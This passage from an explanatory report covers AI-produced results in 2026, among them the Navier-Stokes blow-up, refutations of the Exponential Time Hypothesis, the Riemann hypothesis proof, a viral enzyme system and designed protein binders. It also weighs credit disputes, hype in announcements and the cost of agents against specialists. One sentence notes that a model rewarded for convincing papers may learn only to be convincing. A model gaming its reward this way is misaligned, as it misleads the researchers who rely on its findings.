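Here **u** is the velocity of the fluid at each point, *p* is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and **f** is an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of the fluid. The condition on the right means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Engineers use these equations for aircraft and weather forecasts, but mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer, as one of seven Millennium Prizes.

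OpenAI's agents proved that in the standard model of fluids, a fluid's speed can become infinite. This has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules, but it shows that the model can break down even when its own assumptions hold. Few specialists had expected this ten years earlier.

The prize requires the force **f** to be smooth. Anyone can write down a swirl that becomes infinitely fast at noon and define **f** as whatever makes the two sides of the equation balance, but this **f** will normally become infinite as well, so we learn nothing about the fluid from the example. For **f** to stay smooth, the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms have to grow without limit and still cancel almost exactly. OpenAI's solution does this with a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin strand.

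Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, developed the approach that led to this solution. Scientific American explains that most experts left the force out when they wrote down the problem because they assumed it made no difference. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa saw that it might help solve the problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they stack infinitely many well-behaved solutions into a cascade that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but the combined force was not smooth, and the remaining step was to make it smooth.

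OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in some detail what its staff did. On 1 September they heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They asked some groups of agents for a proof of smoothness and others for a breakdown. They also set easier problems. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a breakdown in the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, switched to a better version of the model when one became available, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The winning group, which had about 10,000 agents, finished 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

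By this account, people supplied no mathematics during the project, but they did manage the research. They chose the problems, noticed which one had become promising and moved resources to it. The shadow-evaluation agents made such decisions badly. The scale is also hard to compare with a person's work, because ten thousand agents running for 88 hours would add up to a century of continuous running time.

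### The dispute over credit

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that solutions of the Euler equations with a smooth force can break down. They had spent about a year using models from several companies, including OpenAI, to extend the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. They were the source of the rumour, though they had not solved Navier–Stokes.

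Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and then adopted their approach, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Buckmaster had also put drafts into Codex throughout the project and asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on them, but added in a statement, "I am not accusing anyone of anything." Bubeck denied that OpenAI had used the pair's prompts or proofs. OpenAI first wrote that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped improve its models. A day after the announcement, it called this "impossible" for the Codex prompts of the previous two months, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

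The similarity of the methods is not strong evidence of a leak. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their methods, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. For the Euler equations, the agents also proved a different result from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, by different means. But the rumour was valuable even if no drafts leaked. Knowing that somebody has just solved a problem is a strong reason to spend several million dollars' worth of computing on it, and researchers normally have to decide whether a problem is worth that much without such help.

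OpenAI acknowledged that the pair had proved the Euler result with an outside force first, and said it would not claim the prize. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, the highest award in mathematics. There is little disagreement on this point. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the harder question of whether researchers can safely use a company's tools on unpublished work when that company might compete with them. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's denial, so the question matters even if the denial is true.

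On 11 September, Tao (2026) announced *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself. It had over 7,000 signatures within a week, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign. His essay on that decision, *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), begins with a failed childhood attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem that taught him a lot.

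### Theoretical computer science and class groups

In October, AI systems overturned several assumptions about how fast computers can solve basic problems. One is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the assumption that every method takes exponential time, at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

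OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), gives an algorithm whose exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*. By Anthropic's account, an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. This doesn't rule out human contributions to the rest of the project, but the core is the part that experts had failed to find and mostly believed did not exist. OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Once people knew the result was true, they quickly made it easier to understand.

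The division of labour was similar in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and APSP asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. The standard methods take about *n*² and *n*³ steps, and many theorists assumed that nobody could lower the exponents. The paper lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers this would save about 1% of the steps, so the interest is entirely theoretical. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams, leading experts on such algorithms, simplified and strengthened it.

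The startup Physical Superintelligence used another unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on typical inputs. Its system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, confirmed in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had read and understood the proof, which Lean had also checked.

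Human guidance was more prominent in Google DeepMind's proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture is a set of predictions about class groups, which measure how far factorisation into primes fails in larger number systems. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026) credits the proof to a team of agents guided by the number theorist Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems. Guidance can mean anything from suggesting a topic to suggesting the key step, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the agents.

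### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on the line with real part 1/2. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis, if true, gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes up to a given number can be from its expected value. That bound is about the square root of the number, times a logarithm.

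In October, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros of the zeta function stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Human experts worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. That day, he and Buckmaster also announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes.

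Alpöge, a number theorist, gives a description that suggests the collaboration became less equal over time. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote, as quoted in McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*. It isn't clear which of them had the decisive ideas.

Nobody has made the proof understandable yet. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said. Alpöge published only the Lean code and a four-page note. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that his attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A mathematician reading 50 pages a day would need nearly 14 years to finish it.

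Philosophers disagree about whether this is a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, had argued the opposite in September, saying that standards of proof have always changed and that the classification of finite simple groups was already more than any one person could absorb. Changing the definition of "proof" would not make the Riemann hypothesis any less certain. Mathematicians can now use it in hundreds of arguments that used to have to assume it. But they had also hoped that a proof would bring new methods, which requires somebody to understand it. Terence Tao wants the profession to give more credit for this kind of work, including giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

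A 900-page draft proof may soon provide something close to a human baseline. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote the draft without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's release. Mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, an expert reached the same result at about the same time, in a form that people can read but need far longer to check.

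### Who did what

| Result | Who chose the problem | Central idea | Check | Who made it understandable | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's 67 problems | Mathematicians | Automated search | Scores | The same mathematicians | Assisted computation |
| Fermat, formalised | Anthropic | Already known | Lean, Buzzard | Earlier authors | Assisted computation |
| Finite simple groups, formalised | Axiom Math | Already known | Lean; definitions still need human checking | Earlier authors | Assisted computation |
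| Unit distances | OpenAI | Model, with known tools | Experts | Experts | Delegated research |
| Bound on zeta zeros | Sumner set a harder problem; the model found this one | Model | Two mathematicians, Lean | Anthropic | Delegated research, with some choice of question |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI staff, after a rumour | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa; agents completed it | Lean | OpenAI, in a written proof | Delegated research |
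| 3SUM and APSP | Unclear | Model | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | The same two authors | Delegated research |
| 3-SAT | OpenAI and Anthropic | Each company's model | Lean (OpenAI's proof) | Outside researchers | Delegated research |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | Physical Superintelligence | Its system | Lean, experts | Experts | Delegated research |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude | Lean, many volunteers | Nobody yet | Delegated research, with an expert taking part |
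| One case of Cohen–Lenstra | Google DeepMind | Agents, with Pagano's guidance | Computer | Google DeepMind, in two papers | Between assisted computation and delegated research |

None of these is an independent discovery, though several come closer than anything in the earlier experiments. The main missing part is finding a question worth answering, rather than the proof or the check. Generations of mathematicians had done that work before the agents started. They had stated the famous conjectures precisely and established that the answers were worth having. The whole field would also have heard of any earlier answer, so it is easy to tell whether one is new. In the bulk release of October, by contrast, somebody has to read hundreds of papers to find out which ones matter.

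### Whether the success will carry over

Fields without an easy, decisive way to check results lack two things that helped here. The first is a way to select correct results. OpenAI could set 10,000 agents to work and ignore every failed argument, because it needed only one correct argument and Lean could identify it. If 10,000 agents each proposed a plausible theory about a battery, a chemist would need months to test each one. The second is a reliable reward for training, since a model rewarded for convincing papers may learn only to be convincing. Williams thinks models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

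However, there is a good case that the agents exercised research judgement, which might also be useful in fields where the final check is slower. Lean can reject a finished argument, but it cannot assess whether an incomplete approach to Navier–Stokes is promising. OpenAI describes formalisation as a separate stage after the agents had reached their solution. During the search, they had to choose intermediate goals, abandon dead ends and recognise progress.

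Checking can also become easier. In February 2026 OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By September a model could formalise a Millennium problem overnight. So even in mathematics, an easy way to check research-level work is very recent, and AI systems helped to create it. Checking could become easier in other fields too, if researchers there can state their questions precisely and trust their simulations.

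The failures on open-ended questions also came from weaker systems with much smaller budgets. Bubeck put the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes result at several million dollars, while each shadow-evaluation agent had a model budget of $3,000, and OpenAI used a model better than GPT-6 Astra. Differences in models and money may explain some of the gap between mathematics and other research. Confident predictions about the limits of AI have also fared poorly. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

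AI's success with proofs will probably spread first to work that resembles mathematics, such as algorithms, cryptography and parts of machine-learning theory, where an expert can at least state what a correct answer would be. The shadow-evaluation agents did not spend their whole budget, so more money alone would not have made them succeed. Better judgement might have, and the proofs are some evidence that newer models have better judgement. But a battery chemist using such a model would still have to make the material and measure it.

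## Comparing announced discoveries with what was shown

A stranger can check a Lean proof without trusting the company that announced it. Nobody can do that with a new enzyme or a possible drug, and most people first hear of such results from a company's post or a headline. The details that would help them judge the result are often public, but in a technical report that few people open. Six questions cover most of what a reader should look for:

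- What did people supply, including the question, the data, the instructions, the tools and the laboratory work?
- How many attempts or candidates lay behind the result?
- What did the developers compare it with?
- Did somebody already know it?
- Who checked it, and how?
- What does nobody know yet?

A result is assisted computation, delegated research or independent discovery depending on what people supplied. The other five questions matter because a system can work entirely alone and still produce something false, already known or unimportant.

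### An enzyme system in viruses

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its agents had found a previously unknown system of genes in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a "Claude-led discovery" of a molecular machine that might become a new way to edit genes.

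The agents were looking for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In bacteria, these enzymes often work with a partner protein and with pieces of RNA encoded by neighboring genes, so the surrounding DNA may give clues to their function. Ordinary software searches this DNA only for features that a programmer has listed in advance. An expert might notice an unlisted feature, but no expert can read billions of sequences. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues investigated whether language models could do this part of the expert's work.

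About 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours on a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. One agent found a row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 letters long, in the raw DNA beside an unusual viral enzyme. *Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese newspaper, reports that the agent then compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and passed the system on for human review.

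Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and the row of repeats. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, a similar row of repeats stores the guides that direct an enzyme to the place it cuts. When one of these viruses infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria in the laboratory, the repeats produced a set of distinct short RNAs.

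"High-level direction" seems a fair description of the prompt, which asked for noteworthy new reverse transcriptases. But people chose that family of enzymes, which has already given biologists several useful tools, so the agents did not have to decide where in biology to look. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) notes, citing the company's own post, that Anthropic's scientists did all the laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six people who wrote the preprint are senior molecular biologists. The project was delegated research by the definitions used here.

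Even a search through billions of sequences would not produce such a row of repeats by accident, because the chance that two random stretches of 200 letters are identical is about one in 10¹²⁰. But the large number of candidates should make the pattern seem less impressive. Among 200,000 enzymes, some will have strange neighbours, and many oddities in DNA turn out to have no interesting explanation.

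Anthropic suggested that this kind of search could cut weeks or months of expert analysis to hours, but it did not compare the agents with anything. No specialists searched the same data, and nobody reported running a standard repeat-finding program on the DNA next to the 200,000 enzymes. Such programs are decades old and would probably have flagged the row of repeats. The agent's advantage was that nobody had to tell it to look for repeats, and the size of that advantage depends on how many specialists would have thought to look for them.

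Nobody yet knows what ART does. Cells and viruses copy some DNA into RNA for no obvious purpose, so copying alone is weak evidence of a function. A set of separate, regular RNAs is better evidence, but the experiment did not show what the RNAs bind to or what the partner protein does. Nobody has shown that ART can edit a gene.

Lucas Harrington, a CRISPR scientist, argued in a widely shared post that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the Japanese version of an article on when AI can be credited with a discovery. The history of CRISPR supports them. Researchers first saw its repeats in 1987, showed that bacteria use them against viruses in 2007, and had a gene-editing tool in 2012. ART is roughly where CRISPR was in 1987, and most such patterns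 never lead to a tool.

### The earlier work in Copenhagen

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who studied these enzymes for a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had already made the discovery. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, according to Recul. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) dates the team's work on these structures to 2022. Mestre had not published the finding, but he had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account.

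This raised the question of whether Mestre's conversations with Claude had helped Anthropic's model. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, brought the story wide attention. Anthropic denied that it had used his work, though Recul notes that it did not answer CNN's request for comment. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of taking anything deliberately and says he cannot prove a connection. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

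Several claims are in dispute. One is whether Mestre saw the repeats first, which dated drafts of the dissertation could show. If he did, Anthropic was wrong to think nobody had noticed them, though it could not have discovered the mistake by searching the published literature.

Whether his conversations reached the model is harder to settle. Yoon and colleagues report that the agents' transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats while reading the DNA, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. This is good evidence that the agent detected the pattern independently, but it doesn't show why the agent treated it as important. A model that had learned from similar analyses might do so more readily. However, two groups searching the same public databases can easily find the same thing without a leak. As with Navier–Stokes, only the company has the records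 that could rule out a leak.

Much of the announcement is supported. In an enormous search, an agent read raw DNA and picked out a pattern that nobody had told it to look for. The repeats are real, and the virus copies them into RNA. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Mestre's complaint is evidence that the agent chose well, because a specialist had thought the same enzymes worth years of study. The record does not support the idea that Claude discovered a gene-editing machine, and it is unclear whether Claude was the first to notice the repeats.

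### Proteins designed to bind

An earlier biological result from Anthropic has a much fuller record. In August, its *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) announced that Claude had designed minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein and blocking or activating it, so a binder can be a first step towards a drug. The technical report is Shanehsazzadeh's *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (2026).

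Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, designed the proteins with open-source programs that specialists already use. For each target, the model chose which part of the surface to aim at. It used one group of programs to propose a backbone, the overall shape of a new protein, and another to find a chain of amino acids that should fold into that shape. Other programs predicted how the new protein and the target would fit together and gave each prediction a confidence score. The model then revised its best candidates and returned 30 designs per target, ranked from most to least promising.

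People supplied the agent with a prompt of about 16,000 words. About a third of it is scientific knowledge that an expert designer would have. The rest consists of instructions for spending the budget, managing helper agents and verifying results. Anthropic revised these instructions over several test runs until agents could work reliably for a day or two. The prompt also required the agent to use a scoring formula the team had tested on earlier data and to try seven named design methods. It did not specify where on a target to aim or what to build there. Once a run had started, people only approved access requests and restarted crashed sessions.

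Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured whether they bound. Anthropic sent every design unaltered and in shuffled order, and neither company knew which model had made a design or how the model had ranked it. The companies' results agreed on 89% of the designs that both measured. Adaptyv Bio has a commercial interest in the outcome, since its newsletter describes a future in which AI systems send their designs straight to automated laboratories. But it could not easily have biased the results towards the model's preferred designs without knowing which they were.

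One of the 16 targets clumped together during the tests and gave no usable data. For the other 15, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound. When the models worked on all their targets in one session, 22.6% of Opus 4.8's designs and 26.7% of Mythos Preview's bound. Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time, but it had 2.8 times as much computing per target.

The headline figure, binders for 14 of 15 targets, is less informative than these rates because most targets received 90 designs and a single binder counted as success. If each design independently had only a 5% chance of binding, 90 designs would produce at least one binder 99% of the time.

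Anthropic also compares its hit rates with the 10% to 15% that it calls typical in the field. That range comes from a public collection with a different mix of targets, and hit rates depend heavily on the target. Of Claude's 90 designs for each target, 72 bound TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, and none bound MBP, a bacterial protein. Without TREM2, Claude's overall rate would be 23%.

A better comparison is with open design competitions, because Adaptyv Bio had tested the entries in the same laboratory with the same method.

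| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

The differences on EGFR and 15-PGDH could be due to chance, but the other four are too large for that. But the entrants included amateurs as well as experts, and they had different budgets. Claude could spend about $10,000 on computing for each target when it worked on one at a time. Its reading list included the results of four of the six competitions, so it could learn from what had already worked.

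For RBX1, Anthropic had the winning competition entry remade and tested alongside Claude's best design. Claude's design bound at 3.9 nanomolar and the winner at 45, where lower means tighter binding. The gap may be smaller, because the winner was measured at 26 nanomolar in the competition itself, and a combined estimate from several measurements of Claude's design is 7.0.

No team of experts ran the same project with the same tools and budget, and Shanehsazzadeh does not claim that Claude's designs beat what an expert would have produced. There is also little sign that Claude's judgement improved the final selection. Its ranking scored 0.48 on a measure where a random order would score 0.35, but the prescribed formula alone, recalculated afterwards, scored 0.52. Claude may have used judgement earlier, in choosing where to aim and which candidates to revise, but the study could not separate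 its effect from that of the quality of the programs and the prompt.

The tests measured only whether Claude's proteins bind to their targets. Twelve of Claude's 150 designs bound to TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation, where several published attempts to design small binders from scratch had failed. Drugs such as Humira help patients by blocking TNFα, but nobody has tested whether any of the 12 designs does this. Nobody has determined the structure of any of the designs either, so all the pictures of Claude's proteins bound to their targets are predictions.

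Even so, this is strong evidence that agents can speed up one part of a specialist's work, running these programs. A specialist normally takes days or weeks to run them for a new target, while the agents ran them for many targets at once in a day or two. Anthropic released the prompts and all the usable measurements, including the failures, so other laboratories can try to repeat the work.

The August post also shows that accurate figures can make Claude look much faster or slower, depending on the comparison. Claude Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's raw files from two routine tests of one compound. It finished the analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and estimated the compound's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's written report had arrived four days after the first measurement, which would make Claude about 250 times faster. But the chemists had other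 work to do, and Anthropic says the analysis usually takes half an hour to an hour by hand, which makes Claude perhaps twice as fast. The laboratory's own records show about two minutes of hands-on processing for the kind of spectrum that took Claude 23, though this comparison is harsh because Claude also interpreted the results and wrote a report.

### A robot scientist for yeast

In Anthropic's projects, people or outside companies did the physical experiments. A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has tried to automate the experiments too. Writing for the university, Wik (2026) describes the system in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*. The group's senior researcher, Ross King, earlier built two robot scientists, Adam and then Eve. The group has now added language models and automated reasoning to Eve.

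People supplied the system with the genome of brewer's yeast, information about its metabolism and the results of previous studies. The system looks for biological questions that seem promising, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and revises its hypotheses. It has more choice over what to study than the agents in the enzyme search, which started with a particular family of enzymes to examine. The choice is still narrow, because the questions are all about one organism that biologists know extremely well, and the equipment limits which experiments are possible. The closed loop is not new either, since King designed Adam to do experiments by itself before large language models existed.

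In the announcement, Wik does not name any of the discoveries, give the number of failed hypotheses or compare the system with biologists. The study appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* under a more modest title about "laboratory validation". King and a coauthor, Ievgeniia Tiukova, say that such systems will for now supplement scientists' work rather than replace scientists, by taking over routine cycles of forming and testing hypotheses. King thinks people remain essential for setting priorities and interpreting the broader meaning of results. The word "autonomously" in the headline therefore applies to the cycle of experiments, not to the choice of research goals.

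### Luna and the Erdős problems

OpenAI's account of how GPT-5.6 Sol trained the smaller model Luna is harder to assess. Sol did only Luna's post-training, although the statement that one AI model trained another suggests that Sol built Luna from scratch. Agents still do badly at pre-training, which comes before post-training.

Sol was also working inside a company that had post-trained many models, so it presumably started with good recipes, data and tests. To judge Sol's contribution, a reader would want to know how often people stepped in, how many training runs failed, and how Luna compares with a version of the same raw model that OpenAI's staff post-trained on the same budget. The project still goes well beyond the small tasks in PostTrainBench.

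In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from the hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a website that records which of these problems are open, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers, and Weil withdrew the claim.

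Finding those papers was useful, because a solution may be hidden in an old article that describes the problem in different words, and an expert who had collected these problems for years had missed several. But OpenAI's staff had presented a successful literature search as new mathematics. They could have avoided the mistake by asking Bloom before they posted.

### How claims grow

The data behind these announcements were mostly sound, and the exaggeration usually arose when people retold the results. Shanehsazzadeh, who ran the binder study, says plainly in the report that it makes no claim to beat experts. Anthropic wrote in a post the same day that Claude can design binders "as well as (or even better than) leading human experts". pharmaphorum dropped the qualification in its headline, *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*.

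Announcements often present one step of a project as the whole project. A row of repeats was described as a molecular machine that might edit genes, and post-training was described as training. The claim about the step itself is usually true and often impressive, but the remaining steps may take ten years.

Announcements can also leave out people's contribution, because companies tend to measure autonomy from the moment the agents start. By that measure the binder project involved almost no human help, although somebody had written 16,000 words explaining how to do it. Bassi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the AI had made its discovery "mostly on its own". This is a reasonable description of the 21 hours of searching, but not of the choice of enzymes beforehand or the laboratory work afterwards.

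The word "new" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the model had not seen the result, that the person announcing it had not seen it, that nobody had published it, or that nobody knew it. The Erdős solutions were new only to the people who announced them. The enzyme repeats may well be unpublished but already known to a research group in Copenhagen.

Not all coverage does this. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) gave the main limitation in its headline on the day of the announcement. Anthropic also said in its own post that the function was unknown. The companies deserve some credit, since critics found most of the weaknesses by reading what the companies had published.

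### Moving the standard

Critics are also mistaken when they change the standard after each success. In October 2025 they could fairly say that GPT-5 had only searched the literature and that solving an unsolved problem would be different. By August 2026, according to Anthropic, AI agents were solving several long-standing Erdős problems a month, and much more famous results followed. A critic who had asked for a new solution should count these. A proof may still use known techniques, or nobody may understand it yet, but these are separate objections and do not support any earlier prediction that AI would not find new solutions.

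The dispute over the enzymes has a similar problem. Biologists get credit for publishing finds of this kind, even if Harrington is right that finding such clusters is the easy part. The people who first described CRISPR's repeats did not know what they were for either. Mestre wants recognition for seeing this pattern first. If describing the pattern in a doctoral dissertation would have counted as a discovery, it also counts as one when an agent does it, and the unknown function weakens both claims equally.

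A doctoral student often gets a question from a supervisor, uses other people's software and sends samples to an outside laboratory. We still credit the student with the discovery despite this help, but we don't conclude that the student could run the laboratory. Similarly, an AI system's result can deserve publication even if Finkelstein is right that such systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts."

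Raising a standard is sometimes justified. The AI Scientist's workshop paper passed peer review, but passing turned out to be weak evidence that a finding is correct, whether the paper is by a machine or by people. A reason for raising the standard is much less convincing if it applies only when a machine has passed the test.

Stating the next test in advance helps, as the scientists in Lee and colleagues' study did when they wrote down their conditions for a good paper. For the TNFα binders, the next test is whether they block the protein in living cells. For ART, it is to find out what the short RNAs bind to and what the partner protein does. If agents propose the right explanation and design the experiment that confirms it, they will have done much of what Harrington considers the hard part, even if a person carries out the experiment.

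## The cost of agents compared with hiring specialists

In 2024 Sakana AI announced that the first version of its AI Scientist could produce a research paper for about $15. This now-famous figure comes from an early stage of the technology. The system started from templates, and a language model scored the finished papers. Kirgis and colleagues note in their survey of such projects that there was no external review.

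Papers written by agents are still cheap. Zhang and colleagues spent about $1,000 on the 117 papers their agents wrote, or $9 each. FARS, a more elaborate system from the company Analemma, reportedly cost about $1,040 per paper. An AI reviewer gave the FARS papers an average of 5.06 out of 10 and Claude Code's papers 5.45, so the extra spending brought no visible improvement. Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a top conference, so the cost of producing a good one is unknown. Finding a good one would also require someone to read the papers. If an expert costs $100 an hour and needs three hours per paper, reading all 117 would cost about $35,000, or 35 times as much as producing them.

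### The cost of a usable result

A fairer measure counts the failures and the expert's time:

cost per usable result = (*a* + *h* × *w*) / *p*

Here *a* is the spending on the agent and its computing for one attempt, *h* is the hours an expert spends specifying the task and checking the result, *w* is the expert's full hourly cost, and *p* is the chance that the result is usable. If one attempt in five succeeds, each success costs as much as five attempts.

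A specialist who does the same work alone in *H* hours costs *H* × *w*. The agent is cheaper if its chance of success is higher than

break-even chance = (*a* + *h* × *w*) / (*H* × *w*)

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's attempt costs $1,500 in model use and computing and takes 20 hours of the expert's time, and that a specialist would need 400 hours, or ten weeks. If both people are paid $100 an hour, the attempt costs $3,500 and the specialist costs $40,000. The agent would then break even if it succeeded in 8.75% of attempts, or about one in eleven.

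The threshold is the same for somebody who tries the agent once and hires the specialist if it fails. That plan costs $3,500, plus another $40,000 with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is less than $40,000 if *p* is above 8.75%. It is also more realistic, because an agent that has failed once may well fail again for the same reason.

The result depends heavily on how long the expert has to spend on each attempt:

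| Expert hours per attempt | Break-even chance | Cost per usable result if *p* = 5% | If *p* = 30% | If *p* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | $40,000 | $6,667 | $3,333 |
| 20 | 8.75% | $70,000 | $11,667 | $5,833 |
| 100 | 28.75% | $230,000 | $38,333 | $19,167 |
| 200 | 53.75% | $430,000 | $71,667 | $35,833 |

An agent can also save expert time without saving money. At the break-even chance of 8.75%, a usable result takes 11.4 attempts on average, and the expert spends 229 hours on them. The laboratory pays the same as it would have paid the specialist, but it frees 171 hours of skilled work. If the laboratory is short of expert time rather than money, the agent is worth using whenever *p* is above *h*/*H*, which is 5% here.

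The formula is unfair to agents in one way, because it assumes that the specialist always succeeds and needs no computing. If only half of the specialist's projects produced something usable, their cost per result would double to $80,000, and the break-even chance would fall to 4.4%.

This comparison also makes agents look cheaper than they are because it leaves out set-up costs. Suppose an expert spends 250 hours ($25,000) building a scaffold and tests before the first attempt. If the system produces ten usable results, set-up adds $2,500 to the cost of each, and the break-even chance rises only to 9.3%. If it produces just one, the break-even chance is 23.3%. Agents therefore compare better on cost for work that a laboratory repeats many times.

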